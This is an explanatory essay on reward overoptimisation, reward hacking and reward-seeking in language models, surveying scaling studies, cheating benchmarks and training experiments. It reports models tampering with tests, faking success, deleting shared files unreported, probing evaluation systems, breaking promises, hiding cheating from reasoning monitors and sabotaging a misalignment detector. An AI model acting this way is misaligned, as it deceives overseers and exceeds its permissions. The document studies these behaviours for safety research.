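When Gao and colleagues optimised language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. This is somewhat surprising, because a more capable policy ought to be better at finding a proxy's mistakes. The larger model performed better at the start and gained less from optimisation. The comparison covered only two sizes, and both models were far weaker than today's, so it is weak evidence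 that greater capability does no harm.

The KL penalty raised the proxy score the policy reached at any given KL divergence without measurably improving the gold reward, so it widened the gap between the two. Its effect on the gold reward was similar to stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings, and they ran all their other reinforcement learning experiments without the penalty.

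### Training without a reward model

Since 2023 many developers have skipped the separate reward model and used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on human comparisons to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Removing the reward model might have fixed the problem if the reward model had been the cause.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC. They tested seven strengths of the KL constraint and had GPT-4 compare each summary with a reference summary from the dataset. For all three methods, as KL divergence increased, the share of comparisons the model won rose and then fell. Under the looser constraints, models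 tended to do best after seeing only a quarter of the training data, and then got worse.

DPO still relies on a proxy, because the rule for applying pressure in Gans's three-answer example can be reversed to calculate a reward from any policy. An answer's reward is proportional to the log of the factor by which training has changed its probability, plus a constant for each prompt. A model trained with DPO therefore contains a reward model, learned from the same limited comparisons as a separate reward model would be and just as fallible on unfamiliar answers.

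Gao's reinforcement learning formula fit the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-n, fit about equally well. The rise and fall in win rates is therefore well supported, but the data don't establish which formula describes it.

Model size had a stronger effect here. The 1-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate almost at once, while the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. This is probably because these methods use a single network as both policy and reward model, so making it larger also improves the proxy. Rafailov and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that developers could use, but neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy at telling preferred answers from rejected ones had much relation to the win rate among models of the same size. Correcting for answer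 length changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

### How far a given amount of data can take a model

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that, with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), so the smaller of log M and K sets the limit.

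The argument treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of n such draws is expected to exceed the mean by at most σ√(2 log n). A policy with a KL budget of K can do about as well as one that picks the best of e^K answers, so its expected gain is limited to about σ√(2K). The data also limit the gain. A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M different answers, and if only a share p of these suit a given prompt, the developers have information about roughly 2pM usable answers. Their expected gain therefore cannot exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), however hard they optimise.

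The two limits meet when K is about log(2pM), and adding pressure beyond that point doesn't help. The table shows where this happens, assuming purely for illustration that 1 percent of answers suit any given prompt.

| Comparisons (M) | KL beyond which data set the limit (nats) | Maximum gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 3.9 |
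| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 4.5 |

Each tenfold increase in data supports about 2.3 more nats, which for best-of-n means drawing about ten times as many samples. The maximum gain grows far more slowly, and a thousandfold increase in data less than doubles it.

A developer could use this rule to adjust a KL budget as data accumulate, but would struggle to set the initial budget because it depends on p, a share that nobody can look up for a real system. It represents how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. If p were 100 percent, 1,000 comparisons would support a budget of 7.6 nats instead of 3.0.

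The theorem also describes a gain that levels off, whereas the measured curves eventually fall. The construction that comes close to the limit uses an ideal proxy, which gives an average score to any answer it knows nothing about. With that proxy, optimising past the limit causes no harm, although it brings no further gain. A real reward model overrates some unfamiliar answers, and a policy optimised hard against it will find them. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the limit as a safe target, because the gain may peak before the limit is reached.

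To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the peak gain followed the square root of log M with an R² of 0.992 (1 would be a perfect fit). Growth in proportion to √M or M fit less well, with R² values of 0.803 and 0.571. But log M without the square root reached 0.990, too close to the first result to tell which fits better. For the larger proxies, the square root of log M fit better than log M.

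The steeply diminishing return to data looks well supported. The experiments mainly tested how the peak gain grows with data, and the advice on setting K relies more on the theory. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than train a policy, and they leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

### Gold models as a substitute for people

It is unclear how far these results apply to human preferences. Human raters get tired, change their minds and disagree with each other, whereas a gold model does not. In Gao's experiment, the gold model also had the same architecture as the proxies, so its scores may have been easier to learn than people's preferences.

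Label noise does not seem to be the deciding factor. Aouad and colleagues repeated their runs with 33.6 percent of the labels randomly reversed, and the gain still grew in much the same way, though the fits were looser. Their gold model and proxies also came from different model families. Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall with GPT-4 as the judge, although this still used a model in place of a person.

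The gold model is itself a proxy for human judgement, and is probably least reliable on the strange answers that heavy optimisation produces. If the proxy models learn some of its errors, both scores can keep rising after a human reader would have noticed the answers getting worse. The measured peak would then come later than the real one, making the results too optimistic. The measured peak could also come too early, if the gold model gives low scores to unusual answers that people would like.

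The shape of the curve is better evidence than the values of α and β in Gao's experiment, because those values are specific to one gold model and one set of prompts. A developer cannot use them to work out when to stop training a commercial chatbot. Tasks with known right answers avoid this problem because the true score can come from an ordinary answer key.

### A flat line that hid a collapse

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used such a key for yes-or-no legal questions. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, on a score that counted citations, legal jargon and words, regardless of whether the answer was right. They separately tracked a true reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer.

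During training, the proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. Accuracy on 320 new questions fell from 50.0 percent to 7.2 percent, although those two measures alone would suggest that the training had achieved nothing but done no damage.

The true reward didn't reflect this because it scored a right answer as +1, a wrong answer as −1 and no answer as 0. Before training, the model answered 288 of the 320 questions, with 160 right and 128 wrong, for an average of +0.10. Afterwards it answered only 35, with 23 right and 12 wrong, for an average of +0.03. The right and wrong answers had nearly cancelled out from the start, so losing most of each barely changed the average.

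A length limit was part of the cause. The model could write at most 256 tokens and was told to put its answer at the end. The proxy favoured responses longer than that, so they grew until the answer was cut off. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot distinguish this from a learned reluctance to give an answer. Running the trained model with a higher limit would settle the question, but they had not yet done so. It is also unclear whether training damaged the model's legal reasoning. The trained model was right on 66 percent of the 35 questions it answered, up from 56 percent before training, but on a smaller set of questions it answered five and got one right.

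No sensible developer would train a legal assistant on this score, so the experiment is weak evidence about how often such failures happen in practice. It is better evidence about measurement, because even with real labels, the true score was a summary that did not show the most important change in the model's behaviour.

### Cheating on tasks that a computer can check

Wang and colleagues rank reward hacking on a four-level scale. At the lowest level, a system exploits a surface feature of the score, for example by padding a response with citations. At the highest, it alters the tests, logs or tools that people use to check its work. This is possible mainly for agents, which are models that act by running commands and editing files. To measure it, researchers give an agent a task with a shortcut available and count how often it takes the shortcut, instead of plotting a curve against KL.

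Counts of this failure vary widely. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects many of them. The evaluation group METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of its attempts at an early version of one set of coding tasks. The coding company Cursor had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a standard programming benchmark, and judged that 63 percent of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

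Asking a model not to cheat does not reliably reduce cheating. In a 2025 test by METR, a model cheated 80 percent of the time both with the original prompt and with a prompt that asked it not to cheat. The rate was 95 percent when the prompt asked it to use only the methods that the task's designer probably intended.

Whether more capable models cheat more often is unresolved. According to Rogero, Cursor found that they generally do, except among GPT models, and the benchmark ImpossibleBench showed the same pattern except among Claude models. On a third benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less often. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a stronger model can find more ways to cheat but can also solve more of the tasks honestly, so it has less need to cheat. Which effect is larger depends on how hard the tasks are, and some models that behave well on a standard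 task cheat on a harder version.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own tests of hacking ability, where a model may attack only certain targets. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in the analysis attempted to cheat at least some of the time, with no clear trend as capability increased. In one test, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, and the attempt set off a security alert.

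AISI used another AI model to search the records for cheating, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because this monitor may miss cases. Asking the models directly could not replace the search, because they did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. A low measured rate can therefore mean that a model seldom cheats or that its cheating is hard to detect.

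### What the low rates in the newest models show

By December 2026 some of the measured rates were very low. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that the AI security company Gray Swan released that month. The benchmark puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. It counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines the goal, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

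OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and rates above 10 percent for models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the two highest rates, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

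All the models faced the same scenarios, so the gap between 1 or 4 percent and more than 50 percent is hard to dismiss, and it suggests that training capable agents does not inevitably make them cheat often. AISI likewise thinks the rate depends heavily on how a developer trains its models, including the training meant to make them behave well. A few months earlier, in June, METR had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on its main set of software tasks.

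Small differences near the top mean much less. If all 25 scenarios counted equally, a model that cheated every time in one and never in the others would score about 4 percent. A single scenario could therefore account for the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the Claude models.

The results also do not show that rates have fallen over time. They compare models with their rivals at one moment, and the older rates come from different tests. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) shows how much the choice of test matters. Across 13 leading models, its rates ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for a DeepSeek model. Its highest rate would have been unremarkable in Gray Swan's ranking, and a model that scored 0 percent on it appeared more than a year before the models that now lead.

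Gray Swan's independence is also open to question. According to Forbes' profile of the company, *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, its customers include OpenAI and Anthropic, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. But Google DeepMind and xAI are also customers, and their models came last. Nvidia, which worked with Gray Swan on the new tests, also did poorly. Commercial ties alone do not explain the ranking, though it would be more reassuring if another group repeated the tests.

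Developers can reduce visible cheating without removing the tendency behind it. Rogero describes experiments in which researchers used a monitor of a model's written reasoning as part of its training signal. Some models kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Gray Swan's results give no indication that this happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, but a low score cannot rule it out, and is weak evidence of how the model would behave on tasks harder than those in the benchmark.

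Even if the true rate is 0.8 percent, an agent that met 100 comparable opportunities to misbehave a day would take five or six of them a week. Ordinary work may offer fewer, since every scenario in the benchmark contains one. Gray Swan, in a report quoted by TechRadar, expects agents to meet such opportunities many times a day and argues that developers should aim for a rate very close to zero.

### Reports from users

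Tests cannot show how often agents cheat in ordinary use. The largest public collection of complaints is a website with 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving, according to Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*. The website's makers gathered the reports from public posts, such as bug reports on the code-sharing site GitHub, and used a language model to sort them into categories.

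Only 217 of the reports, or 6.0 percent, are labelled "reward hacking", despite the site's name. Faked measurements account for 87 and tampering with tests for 45, though a report can have several labels. By far the most common specific complaint, at 43.4 percent, is over-eagerness, where an agent does more than its user wanted. The project's essay of the same title still describes the whole collection as examples of reward hacking. It argues that over-eagerness also comes from training that rewarded finishing a task more than respecting limits. That may well be right, but the reports describe what agents did, not why, so they can't be used to test the explanation.

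The collection cannot give a rate either, because nobody knows how many sessions went by without a complaint. More reports may just mean more users. People who post about software on GitHub are mostly programmers, and they are more likely to report a deleted database than a mediocre answer. The published figures leave out posts from X and records from the AI Incident Database, mainly for licensing reasons, as well as reports classified with low confidence. Reward Hacking in the Wild labels its entries as reports, not verified events. It rates 78.8 percent of them as causing no damage or only a recoverable loss, and 121 reports, or 3.4 percent, as severe.

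However, complaints probably undercount reward hacking, the behaviour the collection is named after, because it looks like success. A user whose agent has quietly weakened a test may see only that the test passed, whereas a user whose files have vanished knows that something went wrong.

Sampling whole sessions avoids part of this problem because it does not depend on anyone noticing the failure. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce sampled transcripts of real coding work. Rogero reports that Transluce found high rates of agents overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work, and that nearly 2 percent of the transcripts contained a flagrant or highly consequential case.

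## What a model learns under pressure

Training adjusts a model based only on its outputs and how well they score. If two rules produce the same outputs throughout training, they get the same scores, so training cannot select between them by how they would behave in situations that never came up. A high score therefore shows that the model has learned a rule that works on the training data, but this may not be the rule its developers intended.

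Many rules can fit the same training data perfectly, which philosophers of science call underdetermination. For example, ten yes-or-no facts can describe 1,024 situations. If a rule must answer yes or no in each, and training covers 1,000 of them, 24 answers remain free. About 16.8 million rules (2²⁴) therefore get a perfect score in training and differ only in those 24 cases. A network's design and earlier training make some of these rules easier to learn than others, but the easiest rule may not be the intended one.

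In 2022 Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent earned its reward by collecting the coin, which was exactly what the researchers wanted. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, because it had learned to run right. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this alongside a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of looking for the disease.

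Better training data would have helped the coin agent, though a better reward would not. If the coin had appeared in different places during training, running right would have scored badly. The usual remedy for misgeneralisation is to find situations where the intended and unintended rules lead to different behaviour, and add them to the training data. This may not work if the unintended rule is to do whatever the grader (the automated process that scores the model's outputs) rewards. A model that follows this rule will score well in every situation the grader covers, including any that developers add.

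### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model during training, the scorer of a test or a monitor after release. The definition applies whether the model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining.

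Reward hacking describes how a model gets a high score, while reward-seeking describes why it acts as it does. A model can do either without the other. A model that marks every difficult test as "skip" is hacking its reward, but it may have learned only a narrow habit, without any notion of a grader. A reward-seeking model may behave perfectly as long as it believes its grader rewards good behaviour.

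Some models write about their graders in their reasoning. Researchers asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, with stray metadata suggesting that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader, and answered 4. But written reasoning is an unreliable measure of reward-seeking. On tests designed to bring out this behaviour, two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent, so they took some of those actions without writing about the grader.

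Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt does not work well either, because a capable model may suspect a test. When the researchers tried this with GPT-5.5, it treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted. It may have done this out of loyalty to the user or to please whoever had set the test.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

To get round this, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs before testing it. They trained it on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook pages that treated a certain claim as true, for instance that OpenAI's grader favours a particular coding style. The documents described what the grader favoured but never showed a model acting on it, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

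The researchers' early attempts, which described one authority's preferences at a time, failed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law required a certain style. It adopted the style because it reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law. A model that adopts the grader's preferred style might be assuming that users prefer it too.

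The solution was to put two authorities in conflict. In one copy of the model, the researchers planted the belief that the grader G prefers a feature f and another authority D prefers its opposite. In a second copy they planted the reverse. They then gave both copies the same tasks and calculated

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

where R is the share of outputs that have the feature. The gap is zero if the two authorities carry equal weight with the model or if it ignores both. A positive gap means that it sides with the grader. The other authority was the model's users, OpenAI's leadership, or a fictional EU law that served as a control. The features were trivial choices of Python style, such as single or double quotation marks, because nobody could say that one option was right.

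Percentage points are a poor unit near 0 and 100 percent, where a rate has little room to move, so the researchers also used log-odds, which convert a rate R to log(R/(1 − R)). On this scale, a rise from 50 to 90 percent is as large as one from 90 to 98.8 percent, since both multiply the odds by nine.

### The rise during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues tested four of the checkpoints, or intermediate versions, that OpenAI had kept from a reinforcement learning run that trained o3 for capability, without safety training. They trained 36 altered copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They then ran the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

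From the early checkpoints to the late ones, the gap between the grader and each of the three other authorities grew in the grader's favour. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little, though they should also have grown if the later checkpoints had simply been more responsive to what they read about authorities in general. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on some sets of tasks, but on two of the four main sets it was smaller and the evidence was mixed.

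The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. In their Broken Promises test, a model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish its task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise. The last column, calculated from these rates, shows how many times higher the odds of breaking the promise were for the first copy.

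| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 68 |

The 87 percent is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards completion barely changed the model's behaviour, while learning that it rewards honesty changed it a great deal. This suggests that the model was already acting as if completion was what counted. In one transcript, which the researchers chose for its clarity, the model recalled the leadership's rule, worked out that an honest answer would fail the tests, and decided to make the promise and then break it. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator, showed the same widening gap.

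The 9 percent figure is not reassuring, because the late checkpoint kept its promises mainly when it believed a grader rewarded honesty. But these checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

### How far to trust the measurement

A method for detecting hidden motives needs testing on models whose motives are known. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's weak training and the original model's existing lean towards the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but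 it is also convenient for them because it doesn't fault the method.

A stronger check used two open models trained by an outside group, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Redwood had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks where they learned to pass by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents mentioned none of the cheats these models had learned, so the models seem to have acquired something broader than a set of tricks. Redwood had also judged, from watching the training, that gpt-oss-120b took to reward-seeking more readily than Kimi K2.5.

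The main weakness is that the rise during training comes from one run of one model. The tasks were mostly short programming exercises, and the researchers had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked reliably. They warn that if the method found no reward-seeking in a new model, this could mean either that the model had none or that the documents had not worked.

That warning applies to the first attempt at replication. In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a project for a training course, and Olmo's training may have been too light or too different from o3's. Still, the result counts against assuming that every reinforcement learning run produces reward-seekers.

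Other evidence comes from inside the networks. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished training environments that were easier to hack from harder ones, increasingly so as training went on. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This suggests that the model had been using information about its grader to earn reward.

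### When learned cheating spreads

What a model learns on some tasks can affect its behaviour on others through reward-seeking, or by changing what might loosely be called the model's character. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts how researchers discovered the second effect in 2025. They trained a model to write insecure code, and it became malicious in general, advising a bored user to try expired medicines. Some of the same researchers later trained a model to use 19th-century names for birds, and it began expressing 19th-century opinions about women. The harmful version of this effect is called emergent misalignment.

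Those experiments used examples that researchers had chosen for the purpose. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning could have the same effect. They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training process where those cheats worked. One cheat ended the program and reported success before any test could fail. Another produced an answer that counted as equal to anything a test compared it with.

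The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also started cooperating with imaginary criminals, reasoning about harmful goals and pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help with the code for their study, it tried to sabotage the work. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, it wrote a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment. Standard safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

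Most surprisingly, the effect of cheating on the model's other behaviour depended on the instructions it had during training. When the prompt strictly forbade cheating but training rewarded it anyway, misbehaviour elsewhere went up. When the prompt said that cheating was acceptable, which Anthropic calls an inoculation prompt, misbehaviour elsewhere fell. Particle.news' *Anthropic Study Ties 'Reward Hacking' to Broad Misalignment* puts the reduction at roughly 75 to 90 percent, although the model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time. The cheating was the same in both cases, so the difference in other behaviour must have depended on what the cheating meant. A model that earns reward by breaking a rule may learn to be the sort of system that breaks rules, whereas one that cheats with permission learns only to cheat.

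The permission may have to be in the prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to convey it through training instead, using about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then practised on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. The documents did not protect it from emergent misalignment. This result is also a reason for caution about Højmark's method, which uses the same technique to change beliefs, although in that case the documents clearly did change the models' behaviour.

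### Less consistent results in open models

Outsiders could not repeat Anthropic's experiment exactly, because its models and training tasks are private. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes an open version that researchers at AISI built. They trained two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of gpt-oss on programming-contest problems with three possible ways to cheat, then gave the models Anthropic's six tests for misalignment, after removing some sources of false alarms from the tests.

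In the experiments where the prompt described the cheats and asked the models not to use them, all four models learned to cheat under most settings. Misbehaviour on the six tests was uneven, and the runs that Golechha and colleagues list as the worst of this group averaged between 4.0 and 6.4 percent. When the models learned about the cheats from documents instead, both versions of Olmo learned to cheat and neither version of gpt-oss did. The worst Olmo run averaged 12.8 percent, mostly because of a 65 percent rate on one test, Frame Colleague. The average over the other five tests was 2.4 percent.

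Some of this misbehaviour may not have come from cheating. Two of the four models became more misaligned after training on the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had not seen this in its own model. Golechha and colleagues also trained comparison models on the same tasks with the cheats blocked. The smaller Olmo still became slightly more misaligned, which weakens its high score as evidence that cheating causes misalignment.

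Golechha and colleagues also found that under a stronger KL penalty, the models still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Without the penalty, the models reasoned openly about the cheat, and misalignment was more common. The researchers suggest that a model that cheats without writing about it may have memorised the trick, and so learned less that could carry over to other tasks.

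In another experiment in 2026, researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b on a much wider range of software tasks and told them nothing about cheating beforehand. Both models found ways to cheat. On tasks where the researchers had blocked the obvious cheats, gpt-oss-120b replaced the computer's command-line program with a dummy that always reported success. It often wrote "let's cheat" before it began. After training, the models also cheated more on tasks they had never seen. But their misalignment stayed close to zero on Anthropic's six tests, except on one that Kimi K2.5 had sometimes failed before training.

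The researchers tried to provoke the effect by adding a notice partway through training that cheating was a clear sign of a broken and unsafe model. Cheating dipped but soon recovered, and misalignment still did not appear. The models never mentioned the notice in the transcripts the researchers read.

| | MacDiarmid and colleagues | Golechha and colleagues | Kimi and gpt-oss experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
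| Models | Claude, after pretraining | Olmo 3 and gpt-oss, two sizes of each | Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b |
| Knowledge of cheats before training | From documents or the prompt | From documents or the prompt | None supplied |
| Training tasks | Anthropic's own programming tasks | Programming-contest problems | Varied software tasks |
| Cheats | A few that always work | Three that always work | Many, some specific to one task |
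| Wider misbehaviour | Broad and consistent | Uneven, mostly on one or two tests | Almost none |

These designs differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but the results rule out some simple explanations. Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b can become misaligned, since both did when researchers trained them to imitate bad examples directly. Models can also become misaligned without reading documents about cheating, as MacDiarmid's model and some of Golechha's did after learning of the cheats only from the prompt.

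Whether learned cheating spreads to other misbehaviour may depend on how many different cheats a model learns. A model that passes every task with the same trick might come to treat cheating as part of what it is, while a model that needs a different trick for each task might just learn a collection of skills. The researchers who trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b proposed this explanation themselves, but only after seeing their results. Another possible explanation is that they trained the models too little. For now, Anthropic's result shows that learned cheating can spread to serious misbehaviour, and the open experiments are good evidence that it often does not.

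In August 2026, Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude, called Hacker-Opus, on the worst training environments they could find. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* reports that the checkpoint they started from never carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, which makes the reward hacking a plausible cause of the attacks that came later. But according to Astral Codex Ten, Hacker-Opus was no worse than the ordinary model on tasks that involved no hacking or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot and refused to escape onto the internet. The researchers could get it to do such things when they told it that it would be graded and made the grader easy to see.

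The misbehaviour looks more like reward-seeking than a change of character, because it spread widely but only to situations that resembled graded tasks. A safety test that did not look graded would have missed it.

### Training good behaviour that spreads

If training a model to behave badly in a narrow setting can make it behave badly elsewhere, good behaviour might spread too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in June 2026 in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write realistic conversations that called for each trait in 12 fields, including health, law and engineering. In one conversation, a warehouse manager wants to install new software on 620 working robots within 50 minutes so that their lights look brighter for a visitor.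 A good answer suggests either a workaround that leaves the software alone or a small trial that can be undone.

They trained two models with the same amount of computing power. One had the standard mix of reinforcement learning tasks, and in the other these conversations replaced 5 percent of the mix. The second model did better on 44 of 53 tests of safety and helpfulness that other people had designed or OpenAI already used. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

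In a narrower version of the experiment, the special 5 percent consisted only of conversations about health, and the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on code. Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model to give unsafe medical answers. Its behaviour on other tests deteriorated less if it had first been trained on the full set of beneficial conversations. The researchers say they cannot yet tell which part of the training gave this protection.

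The traits transferred mainly from one subject to another. They came from the same AI safety literature as many of the tests, so a model trained to be honest about medicine was tested on its honesty about other things. This transfer is useful, but it is not evidence that training in honesty also produces other traits, such as restraint in using power. Jagadeesh and colleagues also checked whether OpenAI models that did well on one alignment test tended to do well on others. The average correlation was only about 0.11, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so there is only a weak general tendency towards good behaviour.

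The tests also can't rule out reward-seeking. A model that had learned that graders reward honesty would be honest in training and on any test where it suspected a grader, much like o3's late checkpoint when it believed honesty would be rewarded. The method of opposite beliefs could help distinguish the two explanations if researchers applied it to these models.

### Why some traits spread

These results call for a theory of which traits become more common during training, and researchers have borrowed one from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, each round of training makes an attempt more common in proportion to its reward. The Price equation then gives the change in the share of attempts that show a trait:

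change in share = Cov(trait, reward) / average reward

Suppose that 10 percent of a model's solutions contain a habit, and that solutions with the habit pass 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the rest. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.009, and the average reward is 0.51, so the habit's share rises by about 1.8 percentage points in one round. If the pass rates stayed the same, more than half of the solutions would have the habit after 13 rounds. The habit only has to occur more often in solutions that pass, whether or not it causes them to pass.

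*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this in a simulation with a trait that was correlated with the quality of an action but did not affect its reward. The equation matched the trait's rise very closely. Since training can only strengthen what a model already does, a rare trait spreads slowly at first. In the example above, a habit that began in one solution in a million would need 76 rounds to appear in most solutions.

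What a model learns therefore depends on its starting point as well as the reward. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* gives a general account in which training selects a pattern of thinking to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets selected, and the model's prior tendencies affect which of the successful patterns wins. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* shows that prior tendencies can matter even when two ways of doing a task earn the same reward. The one the model already uses more often gets more reinforcement, so a slight initial preference can grow into a strong one.

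On this account, the coin agent's rule spread because it worked on every level the agent saw. Reward-seeking works on every task with a grader, which gives it an advantage when training is varied. *Physics of RL* explores that advantage with a deliberately simple model. Let p be the probability that an attempt involves reasoning about the reward, S the average score of such attempts, and L the average score of all the others, which rely on skills specific to the task. Then

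expected reward = p × S + (1 − p) × L

Training makes a model reason about its reward more often as long as doing so earns a higher score than using ordinary skills alone. But the model rarely reasons this way at first, so nearly all the practice goes to the ordinary skills, and the score they earn rises. If that score catches up early enough with the score from reasoning about the reward, such reasoning no longer brings any advantage and never becomes common.

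Training on many different tasks can favour reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader rewards, over skills specific to each task. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 attempts. If there is only one task, its skill gets nearly all the practice. If there are 100 tasks, each skill gets about 100 attempts, whereas reward-seeking may carry over between tasks and benefit from all 10,000. In simulations, reward-seeking prevailed over task-specific skills once the number of tasks passed a threshold, which was higher when reward-seeking was rarer at the start. The relationship between the threshold and this initial rarity was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales.

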